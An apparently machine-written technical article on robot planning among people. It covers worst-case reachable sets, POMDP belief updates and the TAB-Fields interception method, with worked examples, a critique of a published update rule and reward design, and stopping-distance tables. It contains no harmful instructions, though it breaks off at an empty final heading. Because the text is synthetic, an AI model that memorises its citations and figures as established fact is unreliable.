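# Adversarial and Mission-Aware Planning in Robots That Share Space with People

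## What a planner must assume about other agents

Robots that carry hospital supplies, clean station floors or deliver parcels work among people who have no part in the robot's task. Each robot has a *planner*, the software that chooses its future actions from a goal and a model of the world. A map shows where the walls are but not where people will go, since they move for reasons the robot cannot observe. Every planner therefore contains some assumption about what nearby agents (people, vehicles, other robots) will do next.

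*Adversarial planning* assumes that at least one other agent may be working against the robot. Researchers developed it largely for guarding and pursuit, but the mathematics is not limited to those uses. A robot that plans as if someone is trying to stop it may behave oddly around people who have no such intention.

### How a robot chooses what to do

A hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward probably has the software layers that Derajić (2026) describes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. A global planner searches a map for a route, and a local planner uses the latest sensor readings to turn the next stretch of that route into motion. The local planner is the layer that has to deal with people.

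A planner works with the *state* of the world, which includes the position, heading and speed of the robot and of anyone nearby. Speed is included because distance alone does not determine whether the robot is safe. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 0.32 m to stop, so if a wall is 0.2 m ahead, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

To compare possible motions, the planner gives each one a *cost*, a number that grows with whatever the designers want less of. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, write the problem of moving among pedestrians as a search for the path that minimises

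c(path) + λ · s(path, predicted paths of the others)

while the robot's body never overlaps a wall or the predicted position of a person. Here c covers the robot's own business, such as time to the goal, s covers social matters such as crowding someone's personal space, and λ sets how much the social part counts. The predictions enter twice, once in the social cost and once in the rule against collisions. A bad prediction therefore damages the robot's manners and its safety together.

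A robot cannot directly observe much of what matters about people, such as whether the nurse ahead has noticed it. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) survey in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. The designer lists the possible states, actions and observations, then specifies the probabilities of state changes and of sensor readings in each state, along with a reward for each action. The robot keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it cannot observe, and follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

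Suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance that the nurse has noticed it, and that one in five people who have not noticed it will do so within the next second. After that second, the robot should raise its estimate to 60%, even before it looks again. It then sees the nurse drift toward one wall. If 80% of people who have noticed a robot do this, and 20% of those who have not, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

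The best policy weighs what an action earns now against what it makes possible later. With *t* decisions left, the value of a belief *b* is

V_t(b) = max over actions a of [ R(b, a) + γ · expected V_{t−1}(b′) ]

where R is the expected immediate reward, γ discounts the future and b′ is the belief after the next observation. Information has a value in this sum, so a POMDP planner will sometimes slow down simply to find out more. Lauri and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that slows at a junction to learn what the pedestrians intend and gets across sooner as a result. They also cite a teaching problem in which a robot must find and tag a moving opponent. The formalism is the same for the courteous car and the pursuer.

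Exact solutions to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) are practical only for problems with up to a few dozen states, and roboticists long dismissed POMDPs as too slow. Approximate solvers that sample possible futures changed that after about 2000, according to Kurniawati (2021) in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*.

Faster solvers do not help determine the "one in five" in the example above, however. That number is an assumption about how another agent behaves, and somebody has to supply it. An engineer can measure the equivalent figure for a wheel motor on a bench. The figure for a nurse rests on assumptions about human attention. The figure for a thief depends on the thief's policy, which the thief has every reason to hide.

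### Adversaries and people who are only hard to predict

An *adversary* is an agent whose goal conflicts with the robot's mission, such as someone who wants to steal the medicines. A visitor who wanders across the corridor while reading a phone is not an adversary, even if the visitor causes more near misses than thieves do.

More recordings of distracted visitors will improve the robot's forecasts of them, but a thief who learns how the robot forecasts can do whatever the robot considers unlikely. In *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments*, Agmon (2017) calls this kind of adversary strategic because it reacts to the strategy the robots have chosen, and contrasts it with fixed threats in the environment. According to Agmon, most research up to then had assumed fixed threats.

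Definitions of "adversarial" vary. The project page for CMU Robotics Institute's *Inferring Adversarial Intent with Automated Exploratory Behaviors* applies the term to any intent that the robot cannot automatically assume is cooperative. Its examples range from a vehicle actively blocking the way to an indifferent person whom the robot might engage in conversation. Under this definition, nearly everyone in a hospital would count as an adversary. The narrower definition seems better for robots among the public, because a planner that puts thieves and visitors in the same category will misjudge at least one of the two groups.

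### Three models of another agent

Suppose the hospital robot is travelling at 0.8 m/s along a corridor 2.4 m wide. A person 6 m ahead is walking toward it at 1.2 m/s and could move at up to 2 m/s. The gap is closing at 2 m/s, so if neither changes speed or direction, they will meet in 3 seconds, 2.4 m ahead of the robot's present position. Planners differ in the model they use to predict where the person might be at that moment.

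**Anything physically possible.** Under the *worst-case assumption* the planner proceeds as if the other agent will take the most harmful action it is physically able to take, whatever its intent. In 3 seconds at 2 m/s the person can cover 6 m in any direction. The walls cut that circle down to practically the entire corridor floor from the robot's present position to a point 12 m ahead. This is the person's *reachable set*, all the states the person could be in at that time under the stated limit on speed. Every spot in front of the robot for the next 12 m lies inside it, and a robot that stopped dead now would be sitting on its edge. A person who broke into a run at once could meet the moving robot after only 2.1 seconds. (A limit on how fast people accelerate would shrink these figures somewhat.)

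This approach is attractive because the planner needs no theory of human behaviour, only a maximum speed that people do not exceed. The drawback, as Derajić notes, is conservatism. In dense crowds, this kind of reasoning is known to cause the *freezing robot problem*, in which the planner finds every way forward unsafe and stops, although people would have made room.

A predictive planner assumes that some of the person's possible actions are more likely than others. The simplest forecast extends the current motion, which puts the person at the 2.4 m mark. If walking speed varies with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the person will be between 0.6 m and 4.2 m ahead of the robot's starting point with about 95% probability. This range covers 3.6 m of corridor, compared with 12 m in the worst case. A better forecast would also estimate how likely the person is to pass on the left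 or the right.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes the two traditions behind such forecasts. Physics-based methods extrapolate the person's current motion. Planning-based methods assume that the person is a rational agent making good decisions about where to walk, and sometimes infer the person's goal from their actions so far. In both cases the planner predicts before it plans, and the forecast does not depend on what the robot chooses to do. If the person does something outside the model, the planner will have checked for collisions against the wrong positions. Probabilistic planners can also be so cautious that they freeze. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe planners whose uncertainty about a crowd grows until no path appears free.

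**The other agent pursues its own goal but responds to the robot.** An interactive planner's prediction of where the person will be after 3 seconds depends on what the robot does. If the robot moves early to its right, the person will most likely take the other half of the corridor, 1.2 m wide, and the two will be side by side. If the robot holds the centre line, the person has to pick a side late, slow down, or stop. Some planners compute this interaction as a game between decision-makers. Others predict the other agent's motion separately for each plan the robot might adopt, which *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) presents as a compromise between expressiveness and tractability.

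The interactive model also accommodates adversaries most naturally. It predicts that a pedestrian trying to reach the lift will step aside, and that someone trying to stop the robot will step to whichever side the robot picks. In the limiting case, a *zero-sum game*, whatever one agent gains the other loses. An error about the goal is therefore harmful in both directions. A robot that counts on a courteous pedestrian and meets a distracted one has already used up its safety margin, while a robot that expects a blocker may start dodging someone who only wanted to get past.

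### Two senses of "mission-aware"

The phrase "mission-aware planning" has two meanings in this field, and they have little to do with each other.

One assumption concerns the other agent's mission. A robot that knows a porter must reach the lift within a minute can rule out most of the building as the porter's location, even without knowing which route the porter prefers. *TAB-Fields* (Puthumanaillam, Song and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to intercepting an intruder when the planner knows its task but not its policy.

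The other concerns the robot's own mission, and how much risk it justifies. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, consider a robot that maps hazards such as fire or unsafe ground and may be destroyed while doing it. Their planner scores each path as

information gained − η · w(R)

where R is the probability that a hazard on the path ends the robot's run, η is the price put on risk, and w is a curve that can exaggerate or play down small probabilities. Suppose one path yields 3 units of information at a 20% risk and another yields 2 units at 5%. If w leaves probabilities as they are, the robot takes the riskier path whenever η is below 1 / 0.15, about 6.7. At one cautious setting of the curve (their parameter α at 0.5), a 1% risk counts as about 12%.

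Related planners make similar trade-offs. *ARGUS* (2025) balances mission duration against survivability for military ground vehicles. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives the example of a racing car that is allowed a fixed amount of crash risk over the whole race and should save that risk for where the reward is great.

Anyone assessing such a planner should check whose risk it counts. *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (2019) defines risk as the probability that the robot cannot finish its path. That definition is reasonable in a collapsed mine, but in a hospital corridor it would exclude a nudge that bruises a patient without stopping the robot. The racing-car logic is also a problem here, because the spot where a late robot gains most by taking a chance could well be the spot where a person is in the way. These limitations are acceptable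 in work meant for places without bystanders, but a designer who borrows the method for shared spaces has to include the risk to bystanders.

### Avoiding people without startling them

A planner can satisfy every collision constraint and still get in people's way. Two early museum guide robots, RHINO in Bonn in 1997 and MINERVA in Washington in 1998, treated visitors as obstacles that do not react, and still served thousands of tour requests. But Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out that robots of this type tend to block people's paths and to fall into what the field calls the reciprocal dance, in which the robot fails to predict a person and makes a surprising move, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two shuffle from side to side.

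Surprise can also be a physical hazard. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) had 29 people answer a quiz on a tablet while a table-mounted robot arm moved nearby and occasionally advanced toward them, stopping 0 to 25 cm from the tablet. Two coders checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as twitches, freezes and jerks of the head. The researchers calculated how often an approach at a given speed and distance made someone move involuntarily, then capped the arm's speed so that the rate should stay at or below 15%.

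They tried the cap on eleven more people. At 15 cm and beyond, 0 to 5% of approaches startled someone, and at 10 cm, 13% did. At the closest stop, about 4 cm from the fingertips, one coder counted 25% and the other 50%, although the arm was moving at only 3 cm per second. The paper reports success at five of the six distances, but at 5 cm this holds only by the second coder's count of 14%, because the first coder counted 19%.

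This was a small study of seated people and a fixed arm, and the paper says that its results do not generalise. In one respect it probably understates the problem for a corridor. The researchers left each session's first approach out of their map because people startled far more when they did not expect the arm to come at all, and a hospital visitor who meets a delivery robot is usually experiencing a first approach. The mechanism does carry over to corridors. Someone who jumps back from a robot that was going to miss them can land in the path of a trolley, and a forecast based on steady walking will not include that jump. The worst-case assumption does include it, but only by keeping the robot far away from everyone.

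Predictability is therefore a separate requirement for the planner. Motion is *predictable* if an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect it. A last-second swerve may be the most efficient way to keep clear of the person in the corridor and still be unpredictable.

### From patrols to shared corridors

Adversarial planning began with tasks in which unpredictability was an advantage. Agmon traces it through patrol, area coverage, formation travel and navigation. Patrol is the clearest example. Without an adversary, robots guarding a fence should visit every point as often as possible, and a fixed schedule does this well. But an intruder who knows the schedule will cross just after a robot has gone by. The robots therefore have to randomise their movements, using the strategy that maximises the lowest probability of detection anywhere along the fence. Agmon and colleagues proved that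 a computer can find this strategy efficiently for an open fence or a closed perimeter.

The best patrol strategy depends on what the intruder knows. If the intruder knows nothing about the patrol and crosses at random, the best strategy is the traditional one of frequent visits. Agmon generalises this into a "paranoid conjecture" that an adversary is always present and only its knowledge varies, which makes ordinary planning the special case in which the adversary is ignorant. Results for patrol and coverage support the conjecture, but Agmon leaves it open for other problems.

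Surveillance and interception problems are similar, with a robot that gets only occasional sightings of an opponent and must work out where to intercept it. All of these problems assume that the people who matter are on one side or the other. A passer-by is on neither side, so assumptions that suit perimeter patrol can cause problems in shared spaces. For example, random movement makes a robot hard to predict for a nurse as well as for an intruder. The standard model also assumes a rational adversary that picks its best response, but a startled person does not behave that way, and Agmon lists behaviour toward irrational opponents among the unexplored questions. A security robot crossing a hospital car park at night will meet staff coming off shift far more often than thieves, and for the first few seconds of each encounter it may have no way to tell them apart.

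## Predicting an adversary from its known mission

Task-Aware Behavior Fields (TAB-Fields) combine an adversary's known mission with a map to give the probability that the adversary is in a given place at a given moment. Puthumanaillam and colleagues published the method at the 2025 Learning for Dynamics & Control conference.

In the main scenario, a robot has to intercept an adversary robot before it reaches critical infrastructure. The first robot can see the adversary only at a few checkpoints. Between sightings, it has to update its belief without knowing the adversary's policy.

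A designer could guess the adversary's policy, such as always taking the shortest route, but the guess may be wrong. Robust planning avoids guessing by preparing for the worst case, which, according to the TAB-Fields paper, can make a planner too conservative. TAB-Fields instead spread probability over all the routes that would complete the adversary's mission.

### From a mission to a distribution over paths

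The mission starts as an ordinary English sentence, which the designer first translates into a list of constraints. Earlier work covers this translation. Each entry has a goal, a time, a type (exact time, deadline, until, eventually or always) and any extra restrictions, such as a speed limit or a forbidden zone. For each entry, a function f equals 1 for a path that meets the requirement and 0 for one that does not.

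The second ingredient is a *reference process*, Q, which assigns a probability to every path before the mission is taken into account. Q encodes how the adversary can move, so a path through a wall has probability zero.

TAB-Fields then look for a new distribution over paths, P, that respects the mission and otherwise stays as close to Q as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

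D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all paths of P(path) · log [ P(path) / Q(path) ]

This is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as P gives more probability to paths that are rare under Q. The method minimises it subject to three conditions. P must start from the robot's information about the adversary's initial position, it must give no probability to forbidden areas, and the average of each f under P must equal a chosen number c. Setting c to 1 means the adversary is certain to meet the requirement.

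The solution has a simple form:

P*(path) = (1/Z) · Q(path) · exp(−λ · f(path))

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ holds one weight per constraint. The solver adjusts each weight until its constraint is met. When c is 1, no finite weight is large enough. As the weight grows toward infinity, the probability of every path that fails the mission goes to 0, and the probabilities of the remaining paths scale up in proportion.

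One justification for this choice is the principle of maximum entropy, under which the least biased distribution is the one that adds the fewest assumptions to what is known. A second comes from a problem about moving particles that Schrödinger posed in 1931. Suppose that a great many particles move according to Q and end up in a surprising arrangement. *Schrödinger Bridges over Kinetic Swarming Models* (2026) uses Sanov's theorem to explain that, of the path distributions that fit this arrangement, the most likely is the one with the smallest KL divergence from Q. This distribution, the *Schrödinger bridge*, changes the probability of a path only according to where the path starts and ends, so two paths with the same endpoints keep the relative odds they had under Q.

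### A four-step example

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a line and, under Q, moves +1 or −1 with equal chance at each step. Its mission is to be at +2 after exactly four steps.

Q allows sixteen equally likely paths, and only four of them end at +2, those with three moves up and one down. P* gives each of these a probability of 1/4. If the downward move comes first or second, the agent is at 0 after two steps. If it comes third or fourth, the agent is at +2. So at step 2 the agent is at 0 or +2 with probability 1/2 each, and never at −2, where it would be with probability 1/4 under Q alone.

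| After step | Without the mission (Q) | With the mission (P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1: 1/2, +1: 1/2 | −1: 1/4, +1: 3/4 |
| 2 | −2: 1/4, 0: 1/2, +2: 1/4 | 0: 1/2, +2: 1/2 |
| 3 | −3: 1/8, −1: 3/8, +1: 3/8, +3: 1/8 | +1: 3/4, +3: 1/4 |
| 4 | −4: 1/16, −2: 1/4, 0: 3/8, +2: 1/4, +4: 1/16 | +2: 1 |

Each row on the right is a *marginal distribution*, the probability of each position at one moment regardless of how the agent got there. The TAB-Field is the set of these marginals over time.

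Listing every path works for four steps but not for much longer problems, since a robot with four possible moves has more than a million paths after ten steps. The method therefore computes the marginals directly, using iterative algorithms from the theory of graphical models. In the example, the probability of each position is proportional to the probability that Q would bring the agent there, multiplied by the probability that the agent would then complete the mission by moving at random. At step 2 this product is 1/2 × 1/4 for position 0, 1/4 × 1/2 for +2 and 1/4 × 0 for −2. The first two products are equal, so positions 0 and +2 each get probability 1/2. The second factor is calculated by working backwards from the goal. *Control Realization of Schrödinger Bridges over Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2026) sets out a closely related backward recursion for much more general kinds of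 motion.

The word "unbiased" needs some care here, because Q determines everything the mission leaves open. Suppose the agent can also stand still, so that −1, 0 and +1 each have probability 1/3. Ten paths now end at +2 after four steps, and at step 2 the agent is at 0 with probability 30%, at +1 with 40% and at +2 with 30%. The most likely position is now +1, which was impossible in the first version. The mission is the same in both versions, so the change comes entirely from an engineer's choice to allow pauses.

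The prediction also depends on how the mission is worded. If the agent had to reach +2 *by* step 4, rather than be there *at* step 4, six of the original sixteen paths would qualify, and the probability of finding it at +2 after two steps would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Confusing a deadline with an exact time when translating the mission would therefore send an interceptor to the wrong place somewhat more often, without producing an error message.

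### Using the field to choose actions

The planner that uses these forecasts is adapted from Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP), a widely used approximate solver for POMDPs. POMCP represents the robot's belief as a collection of *particles*, each a specific guess at the state of the world. It picks a particle, simulates a sequence of actions from it and records the reward, then repeats this many times. A rule called UCT decides which action to simulate next by balancing actions that have done well so far against those it has hardly tried. According to *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), each simulated trajectory also adds new particles to the beliefs it passes through.

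Ordinary POMCP moves the particles with a known model of how states change. TAB-POMCP has no such model for the adversary, so at each simulated step it draws the adversary's next state from the TAB-Field. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

The printed rule for updating the real belief is

b_{t+1}(s) = η · O(o | s) · P_{t+1}(s)

where O is the probability of the sensor reading o if the adversary is at s, P_{t+1} is the field for that moment, and η rescales the total to 1. Without a sensor reading, the belief is simply the field.

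A standard Bayesian update would start from the previous belief and compute where the adversary could have moved from there. The printed rule omits the previous belief, which causes a clear error in the four-step example. Suppose the robot sees the agent at −1 after step 1. The agent is now three units below its goal with three steps left, so it must move up every time and be at 0 at step 2. But the field for step 2 is unchanged and still puts half its weight on +2, which is three units away from an agent that moves one unit per step. At step 3, the field puts a quarter of its weight on +3, which is also out of reach.

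This error causes an interceptor to waste effort on an empty spot. It is dangerous for a robot trying to keep out of the agent's way, because the robot estimates only a one-half chance that the agent will be at 0 when the agent is certain to be there.

The simulated futures have a similar problem if the planner draws each state from the marginal for that step alone, as the description suggests it does. In the example, one simulated path in four would contain an impossible jump, either from −1 to +2 or from 0 to +3. The paper states that sampling from the field keeps simulated trajectories consistent with the mission and the environment, but this is true only of the individual positions, not of the moves between them.

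These problems don't come from the underlying mathematics, and at least two easy repairs are possible. One is to treat every sighting as a new starting point and recompute the field, which in the example gives the right answer of 0, +1 and +2 for the remaining steps. The planner would also have to track how much of the mission is done, since an adversary that must visit any three checkpoints and has already visited two needs only one more.

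The other fix is to store transitions instead of marginals. *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models* (2026) expresses the same kind of bridge as time-varying transition probabilities. In the example, an agent at −1 after step 1 would move to 0 with probability 1, and an agent at +1 would move to +2 with probability 2/3. These transitions reproduce the marginals in the table and rule out the jumps.

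The preprint does not mention whether the software recomputes the field after a sighting. The authors advertise code on the project's website, and anyone reusing the method should first check the code for this. The strong experimental results suggest either that the software does more than the formula describes or that the test missions were constrained enough for memory to add little.

*TRACE* (Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues, 2025), a later forecasting method from the same group, avoids the problem by working with whole trajectories. It uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, to propose paths for a vehicle that the robot sees only now and then. Such models tend to propose typical behaviour, so a second network suggests unusual variants of each path. A *world model*, here a set of motion limits and rules, then rejects the infeasible ones. Every remaining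 path must match the latest observation, so the system discards any path that a new observation contradicts. The group tested the method with simulated ground vehicles and with two robot boats on a lake, and reports that it covered a broader range of feasible behaviour than the baseline methods.

The TRACE world model also rejects paths that break the domain's rules, including right-of-way regulations. This is sensible for forecasting a well-run vessel, but people break rules, and a forecast that excludes every rule-breaking path also excludes many of the encounters in which a robot most needs a warning.

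### How well it intercepted

The hardware tests used TurtleBot3 Burgers, small wheeled robots with a top speed of 0.22 m/s, as both interceptor and adversary. The interceptor got complete information about the adversary at checkpoints and none elsewhere. Three other versions of POMCP served as baselines. The first assumed that the adversary moves at random within its physical limits, the second assumed that it takes the shortest path to its goal, and the third estimated its habits from the mission constraints and the data collected so far.

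The main measure was how often the adversary completed its mission, so lower is better. The results average 150 experiments per mission type. The table gives the percentages for the ground robots first, then for simulated BlueROV2 underwater vehicles moving in three dimensions.

| Adversary's mission | Random movement | Shortest path | Estimated from data | TAB-POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A within 5 s | 85.3 / 90.1 | 78.0 / 83.5 | 64.7 / 70.2 | 13.3 / 19.1 |
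| Reach A, then B in exactly 5 s | 91.2 / 94.8 | 84.7 / 88.3 | 79.4 / 82.7 | 18.3 / 24.4 |
| Reach A every 5 s | 88.1 / 91.7 | 80.6 / 85.2 | 45.3 / 50.8 | 19.8 / 27.1 |
| Reach A, avoiding the centre | 82.0 / 87.5 | 74.6 / 80.1 | 59.8 / 65.3 | 15.8 / 21.7 |
| Several constraints combined | 95.6 / 97.2 | 88.9 / 91.5 | 80.2 / 85.6 | 30.9 / 43.4 |

On the ground, adversaries completed 13.3% to 30.9% of their missions against TAB-POMCP and 45.3% to 95.6% against the baselines. TAB-POMCP also intercepted them faster, in an average of 297 to 545 steps compared with 852 to 2,312 for the baselines. It required about 1.4 times the computation of standard POMCP, but the paper does not specify whether that figure includes any recomputing of the field.

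These gaps are much too large to be chance. The comparison with random movement shows that knowing the mission helps a lot. The shortest-path planner also knew the mission but did badly, because it committed to a single route and lost track of adversaries that took another. The planner that estimated habits from data did best on the repeating mission, probably because an adversary that returns to the same checkpoint every five seconds provides new data regularly.

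Underwater, TAB-POMCP's advantage over the best baseline shrinks from 51 percentage points on the simplest mission to 42 on the combined one, and its advantages over the other two baselines shrink as well. This contradicts the paper's claim that the advantage grows with the complexity of the mission, particularly for the combined mission underwater.

Several of the percentages in the ground results cannot be shares of 150 runs (27 out of 150 is 18.0% and 28 is 18.7%, so 18.3% is impossible). They may be averages over groups of unequal size, but the paper does not explain the calculation.

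Two gaps in the design matter more for anyone hoping to use the method elsewhere. The paper describes the adversary's missions but not the policy that drove it, so it is hard to tell how varied or evasive its routes were. None of the baselines was a robust planner, so the experiments do not test the claim that worst-case planning would have been too conservative. The experiments were also modest in scale. An adversary with five seconds and a top speed of 0.22 m/s can travel at most 1.1 m, and the interceptor succeeded by coming within 0.3 m of it.

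### What the reward says about safety

The interceptor's reward has four parts:

- +50 for coming within 0.3 m of the adversary
- −30 for a collision
- −1 for every time step
- −0.1 · (v² + ω²) for its own motion, where v is forward speed in m/s and ω is turning rate in radians per second

A 10% risk of collision lowers the score by 3 points on average, as much as three time steps do. Ignoring discounting, this planner should therefore accept that risk whenever it saves more than three steps. If the collision replaces a successful interception, the difference is 80 points, so the risk must save more than eight steps. Both thresholds are tiny compared with chases that last hundreds of steps.

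The step penalty could even make an immediate crash score better than completing the mission. If the steps reported in the results are the same steps that the reward penalizes, the robot lost an average of 316 points to step penalties when it intercepted the adversary on the simplest mission, and earned 50. A robot that ended the run with an immediate collision would lose about 30. This only matters if collisions end the run and the planner hardly discounts the future, and the paper doesn't specify either. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the step penalties could never total more than 20 points, so crashing on purpose would not be worthwhile. A designer who reuses these numbers in another system should check whether crashing scores better there.

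The motion penalty does little to help. It is meant to discourage abrupt movements, but it depends on speed and turning rate, not on how suddenly they change. A robot that jumps from standstill to full speed receives the same penalty for that step as one already moving at that speed. At the TurtleBot's top speed in a straight line, the penalty is about 0.005 points per step.

These settings are reasonable for small, slow robots chasing each other around a laboratory, where the worst outcome is probably minor damage to a robot, but they would be alarming in a hospital. They apply one penalty to all collisions, with no separate term for people. Raising the penalty would help, but a large enough saving in steps can outweigh any finite penalty. The penalty would have to be at least 30,000 to make a 1% risk of collision not worth taking to save 300 steps. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*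 notes that POMCP itself provides no safety guarantee, and proposes hard restrictions on the planner's actions.

The experiments also had no bystanders. The paper acknowledges that its formulation handles static obstacles but does not yet account for moving ones. This is a serious limitation for a robot that shares space with people, because anyone who is not the target is a moving obstacle.

### When the mission is wrong or unknown

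In all the reported experiments, the interceptor had correct information about the adversary's mission. In practice, that information may be out of date, or the adversary may change its mission.

In the four-step example, suppose the agent is really heading for −2, and the robot sees it there after two steps. With c set to 1, the field gives that position a probability of zero. The update multiplies the sensor's evidence for −2 by zero, and the sighting rules out every other position, so the belief becomes zero divided by zero. A programmer would have to add a special rule for this case, and the robot's behaviour would depend on that rule.

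A softer constraint avoids the breakdown. If c is 0.9, each path that completes the mission gets 27 times the weight of an equally likely path that fails, and the failing paths together keep 10% of the probability. The agent then has about a 3% probability of being at −2 at step 2, which is enough for one clear sighting to correct the belief at that step. The framework allows this softer constraint, though the reported experiments do not explore it. For use around people, a value of c below 1 seems a much better default. It would not stop the robot from mistaking a porter for the thief when the porter happens to take the thief's route, because the porter's path also fits the field.

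Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the pursuer knows the mission. In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, two drones chase a third through a city without knowing where it started, where it is going or how it behaves. Before the chase, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train a series of increasingly sophisticated pursuers and evaders against each other. During the chase, a classifier estimates which of the trained evaders the real one most resembles, and the pursuers play the best response to that evader. They report better average performance against a random evader.

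*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies a similar chase in which only the evader knows its own origin and destination. It addresses a problem with switching between trained policies mid-chase. A policy that works well from the start may work badly when it takes over from another, because by then the pursuers are in positions it would not have led them to. *R2PS* (2025) keeps a worst-case strategy but averages over a belief about the evader's position, and reports that this is more effective when the evader could be in many places.

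These methods need less information than TAB-Fields but assume more about intent. Every trained opponent in the ladder is an evader, so the classifier would label someone walking home through the same streets as whichever evader they most resembled. TAB-Fields at least require somebody to write down a specific mission, which another person can check.

TAB-Fields are weaker against an opponent that adapts, because the field depends on the mission and the map and does not change with what the interceptor does. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) describes earlier work that computes deceptive routes against an observer that predicts by maximum entropy, as TAB-Fields do.

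### The same mathematics for ordinary pedestrians

The equations for P* don't refer to hostility. They need a starting point, a goal, some constraints and a model of motion, so they also apply to a nurse walking to the lift. In TAB-POMCP, only the reward introduces conflict, because it favours getting close to the other agent. According to the paper, the framework would work equally well for avoiding that agent, although all the experiments were interceptions.

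Researchers applied maximum-entropy prediction to pedestrians long before TAB-Fields. Puthumanaillam and colleagues cite *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) among several works that use the principle to predict likely paths from a person's destination and the features of the surroundings. *Predicting Actions to Act Predictably* (Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2016), which they also cite, deals with cooperative motion planning. So a robot can reason from goals without treating anyone as an opponent.

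The related *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. TAB-Fields don't use recordings, because recordings of adversaries are rarely available. A hospital robot, by contrast, isn't told visitors' errands, but thousands of people walk past its sensors every week, and their paths could be used to build a much better Q than one based on random movement.

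A better Q would matter a good deal, because most pedestrians with time to spare would walk to the lift and wait, rather than wander at random until their deadline approached. Suppose the agent on the line must be at +2 after twenty steps. Under the original coin-flipping Q, it has an 18% chance of being on the wrong side of its starting point after ten steps. A planner that predicted this kind of drifting from pedestrians in a corridor would keep the wrong space clear, and would probably be slower and harder for them to anticipate as a result.

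Some people, such as a visitor pacing while waiting for news, have no destination that anyone could specify. Without a mission constraint, the minimisation returns Q, so the forecast is only as accurate as the engineer's assumptions about how people walk.

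## Planning against the worst case

A worst-case planner assumes a maximum speed for people instead of predicting where they will go, and accepts only actions that stay safe wherever people could move without exceeding that speed.

### Where a person could be

The reachable set in the corridor example is a *forward* reachable set, because the planner computes it forwards in time from the person's present position. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the set for a single moment from the *reachable tube*, which covers every moment up to then. Collision avoidance needs the tube, because a check at three seconds alone would miss someone who crosses in front of the robot at two seconds.

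At 2 m/s, a person on the centre line of the 2.4 m corridor can reach either wall in 0.6 s, and a person walking along one wall can reach the other in 1.2 s. The robot and the person could first meet after 2.1 s, and by then the person's reachable set spans the corridor. This leaves the robot no room to pass, so a planner that requires a clear path for the whole encounter stops the robot.

Tighter limits on human motion make little difference here. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) mentions a pedestrian model that also limits acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With an illustrative acceleration limit of 2 m/s², a pedestrian takes 1.7 s instead of 1.2 s to step from one wall to the other, which is still too quick to leave a gap.

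### How much room a stop needs

A robot moving at speed v, with reaction time r and braking a, comes to rest after r + v/a seconds. Derajić's example of a robot approaching a wall has only the braking distance, v²/(2a). A person keeps moving while the robot brakes, at up to w metres per second, so the gap the robot needs is

gap = v · r + v²/(2a) + w · (r + v/a)

Take a speed of 0.8 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s². The robot covers 0.16 m before the brakes act and 0.32 m while they do, so it needs 0.48 m for a person who stands still. The stop takes one second. Someone approaching at 1.2 m/s covers 1.2 m in that second, which raises the requirement to 1.68 m, and someone approaching at 2 m/s raises it to 2.48 m. (The separation distances in safety standards rest on a similar sum.)

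| Robot speed | Person standing | Approaching at 1.2 m/s | Approaching at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 0.48 m | 1.68 m | 2.48 m |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.88 m | 1.36 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.54 m | 0.86 m |

Halving the speed to 0.4 m/s cuts the distance by two thirds for a standing person but by less than half for a running one, because the running person covers most of that distance.

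These gaps ensure only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it. No gap could rule out contact, since a person moving at 2 m/s can always catch a robot moving at 0.8 m/s.

In the corridor, a robot that allows for a person moving at 2 m/s can drive for 1.76 s more before the gap shrinks to 2.48 m and the robot has to brake. The person is actually walking at 1.2 m/s, so the robot stops with 0.8 m between them, and the person walks around it. The robot still cannot return to full speed until the person is 1.52 m behind it, since they could turn and run into its back. During visiting hours, such a robot would spend much of its time stopped.

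The robot can do better by slowing down instead of stopping. If robot and person are each half a metre wide and keep to opposite walls, there is 1.4 m between them. At 0.5 m/s the robot can stop in 0.7 s, the time a person moving at 2 m/s needs to cross the gap, so it can pass at this speed without relying on the person to behave well. Planning with the forward reachable set would have ruled this out, because the set does not account for the robot's ability to keep watching and stop later.

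### Safety as a game

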